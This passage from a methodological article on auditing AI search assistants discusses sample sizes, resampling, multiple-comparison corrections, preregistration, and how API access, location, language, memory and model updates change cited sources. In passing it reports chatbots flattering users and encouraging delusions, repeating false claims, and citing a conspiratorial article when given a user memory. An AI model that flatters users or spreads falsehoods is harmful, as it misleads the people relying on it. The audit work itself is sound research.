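| 0 | 4.0 to 12.4 | 4.0 to 12.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 to 14.2 | 3.0 to 13.4 |
| 0.2 | −1.5 to 17.9 | 0.8 to 15.6 |

The EBU did not publish sourcing results for each question, but it listed the questions with the most and fewest significant issues other than sourcing. The rates ranged from 9% for the question of how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump is starting a trade war. A rough calculation from that list gives a correlation of about 0.05. The calculation pools the four assistants, which probably lowers the figure, and sourcing may behave differently. Miller's result for MGSM, where the same questions also appear in several languages, implies a correlation of nearly 0.3, although maths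 problems probably differ more in difficulty than questions about the news.

ChatGPT therefore probably had more sourcing problems than Copilot in this test, but the evidence is weaker than 1,353 answers would suggest. The answers also fall into groups by broadcaster, which the table doesn't account for. Someone with the individual ratings could calculate the difference between the assistants for each question and each broadcaster to see how consistent it is.

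### Are seven or eight runs enough?

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times to track which brands an assistant mentions, and at least eight times to track its sources. They based this on questions they ran ten times. For each brand, they repeatedly drew some of the ten runs at random and calculated how much the share of runs mentioning the brand varied between draws. This variation, measured as the average standard error, was 0.370 for one run and 0.081 for seven.

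These figures are too optimistic for new data because each draw was without replacement, meaning that no run could appear in it twice. Two draws of seven from the same ten runs must have at least four runs in common, so their results are bound to be similar. A draw of all ten would always give the same answer and an error of zero, although ten runs can't reveal an assistant's exact behaviour. If *s* is the standard error for one run, drawing *n* of *N* runs without replacement gives

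$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

With *s* = 0.370, *N* = 10 and *n* = 7, this is 0.081, which matches the published figure. The second factor doesn't apply to independent runs.

| Runs | Published standard error | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.081 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.062 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.041 | 0.12 |

Schulte and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they call their figures a lower bound and say that the error with fresh data would be "somewhat higher". The error would be about 70% higher than reported at seven runs and more than double at eight. Meeting their threshold of a standard error below 0.10 takes about 14 independent runs. With seven runs, the average margin is about ±27 points, rather than the ±16 they report, and it is about ±37 for a brand that appears in half of all answers.

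Their advice to average daily results over two to four weeks has a similar weakness. They compared windows of consecutive days within series of 40 to 46 days. Any two 28-day windows in a 45-day series share at least 11 days, so they will look alike even if the assistant's behaviour is unstable over longer periods.

The recommendation also concerns a single question, so it helps little when an auditor wants an average over many questions. With the variances used earlier, asking 32 questions eight times each gives a standard error of 6.5 points, while asking 256 questions once each gives 2.9 points.

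Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether the same number of runs could identify the item that an assistant most often names first. They had 50 runs of each question and drew samples from them with replacement. In seven out of ten sets of runs, the most frequent first item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs almost always identified it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%.

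When two items come first almost equally often, no affordable number of runs can reliably show which one leads. Distinguishing an item that comes first in 35% of answers from one that comes first in 30%, with 80% power, takes about 2,000 runs of the same question. The same calculation applies to the website that an answer cites first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sensibly suggest reporting how often each close contender comes first instead of naming a winner.

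### Resampling whole questions

The formulas above work for simple rates. Citation share is harder because both the number of citations to a website and the total number of citations vary. The bootstrap handles such measures by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw *Q* questions at random from the question set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
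2. Keep all the runs of each question drawn, and for a comparison, keep all the assistants' answers to it.
3. Calculate the measure from this new sample.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual answers instead of whole questions would treat repeated runs and different wordings of one question as independent, making the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for detecting changes in how models behave, therefore resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. For the excerpt test, an analyst would resample publishers.

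Sielinski resampled individual answers, which would be fine if every question were different, but the model that wrote the questions produced some duplicates. Only 152 of the 200 questions about multivitamins were unique. Grouping the answers to identical questions when resampling would probably widen those intervals slightly.

Sielinski also used the bootstrap to estimate how many questions an audit of citation share needs. To get an interval no more than 5 points wide for the most-cited websites, Gemini required about 30 to 50 questions, Perplexity about 100 and SearchGPT at least 150. These figures apply to consumer questions in February 2026. The order reversed for citation prevalence, with SearchGPT needing the fewest questions to reach a target width of 15 points. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before using a sample size from another study.

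The bootstrap only draws from the answers already collected, so if none of them fail, every resample will also have a failure rate of zero. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few groups, such as 20 publishers.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of eight assistants allows 28 comparisons between pairs. If all eight were equally good and the auditor tested each pair at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms would be 1.4. Splitting the results by topic or type of fault would add more comparisons, and so more false alarms.

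The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by *k*, the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/*k*, the next with 5%/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest *j* for which the *j*th smallest p-value is at most *j* × 5%/*k*, and counts that difference and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

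Suppose an audit compares four assistants in pairs, and the six comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.200. Without correction, five of the differences are significant at the 0.05 level. Four remain significant with Benjamini–Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm suits an audit that will publicly name one company as worse than another, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to study further.

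The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the article. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg across all pairs. To tell 30% from 25%, an auditor needs about 1,250 independent answers per assistant without a correction, and about 2,500 with a Bonferroni correction for 28 comparisons.

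### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who has one main comparison, chosen before seeing any data, doesn't need to correct it for the others. To show that the choice really came first, the auditor can preregister the study by depositing a dated plan in a public registry. The plan should state:

- the target quantity, the question set and the main comparison
- the number of questions and runs, with the assumptions behind them
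- how to treat failed requests, dead links and answers without citations
- how to group answers when calculating intervals
- when to stop collecting data

The last item matters because an auditor who keeps checking the results and stops at the first significant difference will report too many false differences. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is also risky. In Sielinski's data, SearchGPT's intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened again as questions were added, so Sielinski recommended fixing the sample size beforehand.

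Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, proposed instead that the auditor collect data until the ranking of websites has settled and the differences between their citation shares exceed the uncertainty in them. This could save money when the differences are large. But an auditor who uses such a rule should write it down in advance and simulate it on earlier data to check that the final intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

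The plan should also say how small a difference must be to count as unimportant. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two assistants are equally good, since a small study can miss a real one. If the EBU had decided beforehand that gaps under 5 points were unimportant, the interval from −3.2 to 4.4 would have supported calling Copilot and Perplexity equivalent, provided the answers were independent. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.05, and the analysis didn't account for both assistants getting the same questions, the interval would widen to −4.9 to 6.1 and no longer support that claim.

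Before the main comparison, the auditor can test the whole procedure on a case with a known result, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does by comparing two samples from the same model. To do this with an assistant, the auditor would run the question set twice and analyse the two sets of answers as if they came from different products. If many more than 5% of such trials show a significant difference, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the auditor has overlooked a way in which the answers are grouped.

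## Comparing access routes, locations and accounts

A margin of error covers only the conditions under which the auditor collected the answers. If every answer came through an API, from one city and without a user account, the result may not hold for someone who asks the same question in the ChatGPT app at home. Auditors can find out how much each condition matters by changing one at a time and comparing the resulting difference with the noise between twins.

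### Does an API give the answers that users see?

A question can reach the model by two access routes, the consumer website or app and the API. Many auditors choose the API because it is easier to automate and lets them specify the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two routes give equally good answers. They compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, standard tests of abilities such as reasoning or of faults such as social bias. They asked every question five times through each route, using new accounts with memory turned off. Each session waited until the others were ready, so paired requests went out within seconds of each other.

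The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the website answers, and repeated API answers agreed with each other slightly more often (96.9% against 94.8%). The size and direction of the accuracy gap varied between tests. When the researchers ranked the seven systems on each test, the correlation between the API and website rankings averaged only 0.52. An auditor who compares assistants through their APIs could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

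The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding copies of the companies' hidden instructions, which circulate publicly for five of the models. This made API answers about as variable as the website's, but the average accuracy gap for those models only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average ignores the direction of each gap, which is one reason it exceeds 3.4.) Changing the temperature did not help either. The remaining gap could come from other parts of the website's system. It could also come from a different model version, since the companies don't disclose exactly which version answers a request.

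The study provides only indirect evidence about sourcing, because the researchers turned web search off for ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it. It shows that access routes can differ even without a search, but it doesn't show whether they cite different pages.

An API model that a company offers for testing its website can also behave differently from the website. OpenAI's documentation lists two API models for evaluating ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared both with their website versions in long conversations about conspiracies and delusions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API.

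### Different routes, different sources

Direct comparisons of citations find large differences. In their audit of product recommendations, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API right after capturing the website's answer. The table shows the average overlap between the websites cited in two answers to the same question.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two website answers | 0.26 | 0.30 |
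| Two API answers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One website answer and one API answer | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Difference beyond noise | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last row is the average of the first two rows minus the third, following the formula from *Ask Again*. The time between requests doesn't explain the low overlap between routes, since requests to different routes were only moments apart, while repeated requests to the same route were about two hours apart.

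The APIs and websites also tended to cite different kinds of site. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia more often than its website did, and technology publishers such as TechRadar less often. The models may also have differed, because the researchers could only choose the API models that seemed closest to those on the websites.

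The choice of access route could reverse a conclusion about whether ChatGPT favours news publishers that are OpenAI's business partners. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's website with its API on questions about news in German-speaking countries. According to The Decoder, the study covered more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Two titles owned by Axel Springer, which licenses its content to OpenAI, received about 13% of the website's citations but only 2% of the API's. *Die Welt* ranked first on ChatGPT's website and 61st through the API. An auditor with only API data would have found little sign that ChatGPT favours Axel Springer. The website data alone don't prove that it does, because both titles are prominent in Germany, but they give a reason to investigate.

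An API isn't a good substitute for the website, even when questions are repeated. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 questions 20 times each on ChatGPT's website and through OpenAI's API. With GPT-5.5, the API's combined citations for a question included, on average, only 13% of the pages and 24% of the sites that the website cited. Adding every page that the API's search returned and five pages of Google results raised these figures to 26% and 49%. The study's website citations include supporting pages that ChatGPT may not display separately, so the figures for visible links could differ.

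Even the share of answers with a citation doesn't differ consistently between assistants and their APIs. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked several assistants and their APIs about mental health. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. The table shows the results for ChatGPT.

| Questions | Website answers with a citation | API answers with a citation |
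|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) | 79% | 88% |
| Mental health (*Sources of Truth*) | 86% | 50% |
| Social bias (Encarnación and colleagues) | 47% | 32% |
| Safety (Encarnación and colleagues) | 61% | 74% |

In the mental health study, the API model used web search for only half of the questions and cited 31 different sites in total, while ChatGPT's website cited 641 for the English questions alone. The API model was small, which may explain part of the gap. But Encarnación and colleagues used the API version of the website's default model, and the direction of the difference between the API and the website still depended on the questions. Auditors therefore can't use a standard correction to estimate the website's results from the API's.

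Auditors can still use an API to study the products that developers build on it, or to test how a model chooses among search results. But a claim about what readers see needs answers collected from the website or app. Collecting them there may lose less information than auditors expect. Jiang and colleagues recovered ChatGPT's search queries from the data that the website sends to the browser, in all 1,600 runs with GPT-5.5 and 1,339 of 1,600 with GPT-5.3. Two of their sessions switched to a different model without warning, after 14 and 16 answers, so auditors should save the model label with every answer when the product provides one.

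### Location

An assistant can get a user's location from a city declared in an API request, or the company can infer it from the user's internet address. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, tested these two methods separately in October 2026, using 31,200 answers from the APIs behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

They wrote 300 questions, none of which named a place. A third asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a third had answers that depend on the place ("how much is sales tax on a car") and a third were not local ("best robot vacuum"). For ChatGPT, they declared 15 US cities and four cities abroad as the location while sending every request from one network. They then declared no location and sent the questions to both assistants from Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

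They sent every request twice and calculated a localization index from the overlap of the cited websites:

$$\text{localization index} = \bar{J}_{\text{same place}} - \bar{J}_{\text{different places}}$$

This is the twin-control subtraction with overlaps instead of differences, so zero means that location has no effect beyond noise.

| Comparison | Near me | Depends on the place | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
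| ChatGPT, two declared US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, two declared countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, networks in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, networks in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT used the declared city and ignored the network location. Gemini used the network's country, and declared coordinates had no effect in a pilot. Gemini did not distinguish between New York and Los Angeles, but its sources changed between countries, even for questions such as which robot vacuum is best.

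These numbers can make a change look smaller than it is, because the index can't exceed the overlap between twins. When ChatGPT answered "near me" questions, two identical requests shared only 23% of their recommended businesses, and two requests with different declared locations shared 4%. The difference is only 0.19, but changing the location removed more than four-fifths of the overlap between identical requests. Auditors should publish both overlaps along with the index.

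Location affected ChatGPT's sources at two stages. The model named the location in all its searches for "near me" questions and in 48% of its searches for place-dependent questions. The search system also adjusted results for location, since sources still differed by 0.17 between answers when neither answer's queries named it.

An empty location field still affects the results. Without a declared city, ChatGPT answered 63% of "near me" questions by asking for one. When it did search, its sources resembled those for US cities. A researcher in London who used both APIs with default settings would therefore get roughly American sources from ChatGPT and British ones from Gemini, and could mistake this for a difference in the companies' editorial choices.

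The study used small models, although a larger ChatGPT model responded to location at least as strongly in a check with 60 questions. A more serious limit is that consumer websites may handle location differently. Visitors to ChatGPT's website don't fill in a location field for each question, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may use an approximate location when it searches, so the finding that ChatGPT ignores the network may apply only to the API. Chen and Koudas also connected through commercial data centres, and Gemini might distinguish between cities when people connect from home.

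### Language

The language of a question can change the sources even when the user stays in one place. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese. They submitted both versions to Google and to Baidu, a Chinese search engine, from Milan in June and July 2026. Google displayed an AI overview for about 97% of the queries in either language. Baidu displayed one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones.

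The sites Google cited across all the Chinese queries had an overlap of only 0.03 with those it cited across the English ones. The sites Google and Baidu cited in Chinese also had an overlap of 0.03. Yet answers to the same query were fairly close in meaning, with median similarities between 0.70 and 0.81, where 1 means identical.

Separating the effects of language and search engine would require enough overviews from each engine in each language, but Baidu produced only 20 in English. Comparing the two sets of Google results does hold the engine constant. The researchers ran each query once, so they could not measure noise directly. However, repeated AI Overviews in other studies overlapped by 0.46 to 0.66, so chance is unlikely to explain an overlap of 0.03.

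An assistant may also search in a different language from the question. For Chinese questions, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's fast mode searched only in English in about 70% of runs, whereas GPT-5.2's had searched in both languages in 97%. If a Chinese reader receives mostly English sources, the cause may therefore be the model's search queries rather than a lack of Chinese coverage. Auditors can check this by saving the queries. Fluent speakers should also review the translated questions, as a fluent speaker did for 100 of Li and colleagues' question pairs. Even if the translations are good, speakers of the two languages may not ask the same things.

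### Accounts and memory

An assistant may draw on a logged-in user's history when it answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States enter 13 questions in their own accounts and paste back the answers. They also put the questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API. Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers to a request for five companies the user might like, but in only 35% of the answers users received.

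The researchers also tried to imitate users through the API with three kinds of sock puppet:

- a random conversation from a public collection of chats, placed before the question
- past conversations from the same collection, chosen for their relevance to the question
- a short description of an invented person, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health

On the recommendation questions, the answers real users received varied more than those from the API or from the two kinds of puppet with chat histories. The invented descriptions tended to produce even more variation than real users saw. A sock puppet can therefore exaggerate personalization, and even if puppets' answers varied as much as real users' answers, that wouldn't show that both groups received the same answers.

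The fall from 93% to 35% could reflect the access route as well as personalization. The users' answers differed from the API's in access route, memory and location, and the study had no logged-out website answers to separate these effects. It also measured recommendations rather than sources, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from chat records that 80 users had donated. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no detectable request to remember anything. An audit's own questions can therefore add memories to a sock puppet account. An auditor who asks a dozen questions about vaccines may end up testing an account whose memories describe a user worried about vaccines. Restoring the original memories before every question avoids this.

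Direct evidence on whether memory changes which sources are cited is recent. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (August 2026) found no earlier study of how personalization affects citations. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) did vary the user's role when asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini medical questions. Of 442 studies included in Cochrane reviews, which assess medical evidence, the chatbots cited 249 for patients, 272 for clinicians and 314 for researchers. However, these roles were part of the test conditions, whereas a memory can influence an answer without the user mentioning it.

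Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated the effect of memory in October 2026. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. Only a short memory about the user varied, while every model received the same ten search results for each question: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones and one article with a false or conspiratorial claim. The balance score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones among the first three citations, divided by the number of citations counted.

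| Memory | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | Publisher among the first three sources 33 to 39 points more often |
| Identifies as a Republican | Balance moves right by 0.125 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | Balance moves left by 0.035, not distinguishable from zero |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | Balance moves right by 0.123, and the false or conspiratorial article appears 6.3 points more often |
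| Works as a professor or an estate agent | No clear effect |
| Keeps a houseplant | No clear effect |

In an answer with three sources, replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one moves the score by 0.67. A shift of 0.125 is therefore like making that replacement in about one answer in five.

The overall increase was 6.3 points, but the models differed widely. With the memory about distrust, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's three models never cited it. The Claude models cited six or seven of the ten results on average and OpenAI's about three, so the Claude models had more chances to include it. An answer can also cite an article to reject it, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement. Because this memory combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, the experiment can't show which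 of the two mattered.

Hagar used open-source software instead of the ChatGPT or Claude website, and placed the memory directly before the question. A consumer product might not retrieve that memory at all, which would make the effect smaller. It might also use the memory to write its search queries, which the experiment could not capture because its search results were fixed. The experiment is strong evidence that a single remembered sentence can change which sources a model cites, but how often this happens to real users is unknown.

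### One audit that tests all of these

An auditor can test these conditions in a single audit by starting from a clean baseline and changing one feature at a time. The design below uses 100 questions and sends each twice under every condition. Chen and Koudas's intervals from 100 questions extended about 0.03 or 0.04 on either side of the estimate, so a sample of this size can detect moderate effects on source overlap. The costs assume $2 to collect and score each answer.

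| Condition | Compare with | Answers per assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: website, logged out, home city | Its own twins | 200 | $400 |
| API, same declared city and network | Baseline | 200 | $400 |
| Website from another country | Baseline | 200 | $400 |
| Website, questions in another language | Baseline | 200 | $400 |
| New account with an irrelevant memory | Baseline | 200 | $400 |
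| Same account with a relevant memory instead | Irrelevant memory | 200 | $400 |
| Panel of 50 real users | Their own repeated answers | 500 | About $1,450 |

The account with an irrelevant memory, such as Hagar's houseplant, lets the auditor separate the effect of having an account from the effect of what the assistant remembers. The auditor can ask the assistant to save each memory, then check the settings page to confirm it did. The auditor should send all versions of a question at the same time. Collecting the 1,000 automated website answers would take 20 hours at 150 requests every three hours, the limit Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves. The budget excludes software development, subscriptions, internet connections abroad and translation. Automating a consumer website may breach its terms of use.

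This design can miss combinations, such as a memory that affects answers in only one country. The panel of real users checks for effects that the artificial profiles missed. Each person could ask five of 50 questions, twice each in new chats, with five people assigned to each question. If one person's repeated answers share 40% of their websites and two people's answers share 30%, the difference of 10 percentage points combines the effects of their accounts, locations and devices. If none of the artificial profiles produced an effect larger than 2 percentage points, they have probably missed something important about real users. The noise estimate may be slightly too low, because an assistant that can refer to past chats could repeat its first answer.

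Paying 50 people for 45 minutes each costs $450 at the $12 an hour that Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid, plus the recruitment company's fee. Scoring their 500 answers costs up to $1,000 more. The auditor will probably need to invite about 100 people, because half of those who started the 2025 study didn't finish. Some didn't want to log in to a chatbot account and others found the chatbot too slow, so those who remained may have used chatbots more than most people do.

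Auditors who use a panel must also protect its members' privacy, because an answer from a personal account can reveal what the assistant has stored about the account's owner. Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the memories and found personal data in 28% of them. They classified 7% as belonging to the special categories, such as health, that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. The labels were imperfect, matching human labels 74% of the time on average.

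An auditor who collects this kind of data under the GDPR needs a legal basis, such as consent. Special categories of data, which include political opinions, generally require explicit consent or another specific exception. The auditor also has to tell participants why the data are needed and how long they will be kept, collect only what the study requires, store the data securely and let participants withdraw their consent. A study that poses a high risk to participants requires a written assessment of that risk before it begins. Universities usually also require an ethics review.

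An auditor studying sources rarely needs a participant's saved memories. The participant can report whether memory is on and send only the answer and its links. Wang, Ho and Koyejo made copying the memory log optional and paid an extra $0.40 for it. They also asked for public links to some chats to verify the pasted answers. Of the 32 usable chat links in a sample of 50, four exposed earlier conversation as well as the answer. A screenshot of the answer alone would be safer, and the auditor can delete it after checking the answer's links against it.

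## Following assistants over time and across model versions

An audit describes the assistants only on the days when the auditor collected the answers, even if it covers every access route and kind of account. A second audit a few months later often produces a different figure. The difference may come from changes in the assistant, the news, the web or the auditor's method.

### Three reasons for a different result

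Auditors usually want to measure the effect of changes the company makes to its assistant. The company can release a new model, edit the hidden instructions or send free users to a cheaper model, with or without an announcement.

A correct answer can become wrong just because the news changes. In the EBU study, ChatGPT told Finland's Yle on 28 May 2025 that Francis was the pope. Francis had died in April, so the same answer would have been correct in March. Other questions become easier with time. Death tolls, for example, usually settle once the rescue work ends. In the same study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues other than sourcing.

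Publishers can also change an assistant's citation counts by adding or lifting a crawler block between two audits, even if the assistant has stayed the same.

Auditors often improve their methods between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare. When Lenz Research repeated a study of how models judge factual claims, it expanded the rating scale, asked for reasoning before each verdict, went from four models to five and used entirely new claims. Together, these changes make it impossible to say why a result differs from the earlier one. Journalists sometimes compare studies that have even less in common. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) quotes error rates from the Tow Center's excerpt test and says they "have not improved", but supports this with a different test, of how chatbots answer questions about news.

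A score can also change for reasons that don't matter to users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early warning about unannounced changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Critics objected that part of the decline it reported was a change of format. The newer GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the code as a failure because it didn't run as delivered. An audit of sources could go wrong in the same way if its software looks for numbered footnotes and the assistant replaces them with buttons showing the publisher's name.

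### What it means to repeat an audit

| What the auditor repeats | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis, on saved answers | Answers and saved pages | The scoring or the calculation differs |
| The collection, on the same version | Questions and method | Chance, a change on the web or an unannounced update |
| The whole test, on a new version | Questions and method | The earlier finding was specific to the old version, or one of the causes above |

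Only the first kind of repetition can show that the original auditor made a scoring mistake. If the second or third gives a different result, both results may be correct for their dates.

A general conclusion can also hold from one round to the next when the exact numbers change. Gemini had the highest rate of significant sourcing issues in both rounds of the BBC's testing, although the other three assistants improved. An auditor can therefore state in advance which conclusion the next round will test, such as the order of the assistants or the size of a gap.

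### Ten weeks of the same questions

Few audits have asked the same questions every day for months. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity. For ten weeks, Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day, then annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five chatbots in a test that TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reported on 15 October. One answer a day from each would make 7,700 answers to the 22 questions.

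The fact checkers scored factuality, transparency (including the citing of good sources), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact calls the overall picture "mixed", which is milder than the headline in Disrupts. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four. The models were also uneven in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases their answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

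An assistant's answer can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday by chance, even if nothing changed overnight. If a model has a constant 20% chance of answering a question wrongly, the chance that it is wrong on one day and right on the next is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so this would happen about 11 times in ten weeks of daily tests. If an update had fixed the fault, the auditor would see mostly wrong answers up to some date and mostly right ones after it. An auditor can distinguish these patterns with daily tests, but not with two audits ten weeks apart.

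Timeliness and consistency can also conflict. An assistant that gives the same answer after a benefit rate has changed is consistent but wrong. The answer key therefore needs a start and end date for every correct answer, and consistency should count in an assistant's favor only between those dates.

Full Fact plans more reports over the next year, and it published its questions and benchmark answers with the first one. Publishing them lets outsiders check the scoring, but an assistant that searches the web could find the answers on Full Fact's site. Later scores might then rise even if the assistants hadn't improved in general. Lenz Research dealt with a similar risk by excluding its website from the models' searches where the API allowed it. Another solution is to keep some of the questions secret until the series ends.

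A publisher can also study how assistants respond to a change on the web by testing them before and after it publishes an article. In an earlier test, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content and false claims before and after it wrote about them, and several models gave misinformation both times. If the two rounds are close together, the model has little time to change, so the main difference is the new fact check. A model that is still wrong after publication may have retrieved the fact check and not used it, but it also may not have searched, or the page may not have been indexed yet.

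### One Grok product, two opposite scores

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) provides the clearest case of a change in a product. The researchers asked Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The statement starts from accepted ideas about evolution, then claims that migration and mixing erode the benefits of a population's genetic continuity, a conclusion that mainstream biology rejects. The researchers ran the test four times, through the companies' APIs and by hand on their free websites. The table shows Grok's average scores.

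| Date | Model label | Website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 (from 70 to 75) | 24.8 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 (from 0 to 42) | 75.0 |

An auditor who used only the API would have missed both of the large changes on the website. The API scores also work as a control. The score for each model label hardly moved, so the prompt's wording and new scientific evidence are unlikely to explain the website's changes.

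Scarso and colleagues attribute the first change to a "silent patch". On 7 November Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a post about an update to Grok's hidden instructions, but the company documented nothing officially. The researchers say the change happened overnight, although they have no data between 3 and 8 November. The new website scores are close to the 70.0 and 74.8 that xAI's two Fast models later scored through the API, so the website may instead have started using a Fast model under the old label.

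The February average of 5.5 comes from 15 runs, of which 13 returned zero and the others 40 and 42. The researchers interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because they came without any reasoning, unlike the scores from Grok's other modes. The missing reasoning is not strong evidence, since the researchers had prompted the models to give a number and no explanation. Grok's website still scored a statement of basic evolutionary theory correctly, so it had not begun to answer zero to everything. xAI may instead have changed how the website treats this subject. In one run, however, the model answered 40 and then added 0, which suggests instability.

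The study used a single disputed statement and measured a score instead of sources, so it can't show how often an assistant's citations change this much. It does show that answers can change while the model label stays the same.

### When assistants stop declining

A change in how often assistants refuse can distort a comparison. On Claude's website, Opus 4.1 refused to rate the disputed statement in all 15 runs in November. In February, its successor, Opus 4.6, rated it 15 out of 100. Scarso and colleagues average only the answers that contain a number, so a model that stops refusing can change the average even if its other answers stay the same.

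NewsGuard's audits of false claims show how large this effect can be. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reproduces the figures in the first two rows, and the last two rows follow from those figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

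The share of prompts that produced a false claim nearly doubled, rising 17 points, but the share that produced an answer without one also rose. Among the answers given, the share containing a false claim rose 9 points. The first row is more useful to someone who relies on the chatbot for every question, while the last row is better for judging how reliable an answer is once the chatbot gives one.

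NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. The fall from 35% is hard to interpret because this audit covered 11 chatbots instead of 10 and used ten false claims that were spreading at the time, which could have been easier. According to its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard normally publishes only the combined rate, but it named the chatbots in its anniversary edition because a year of audits had produced enough data on each.

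### Did the BBC's results improve?

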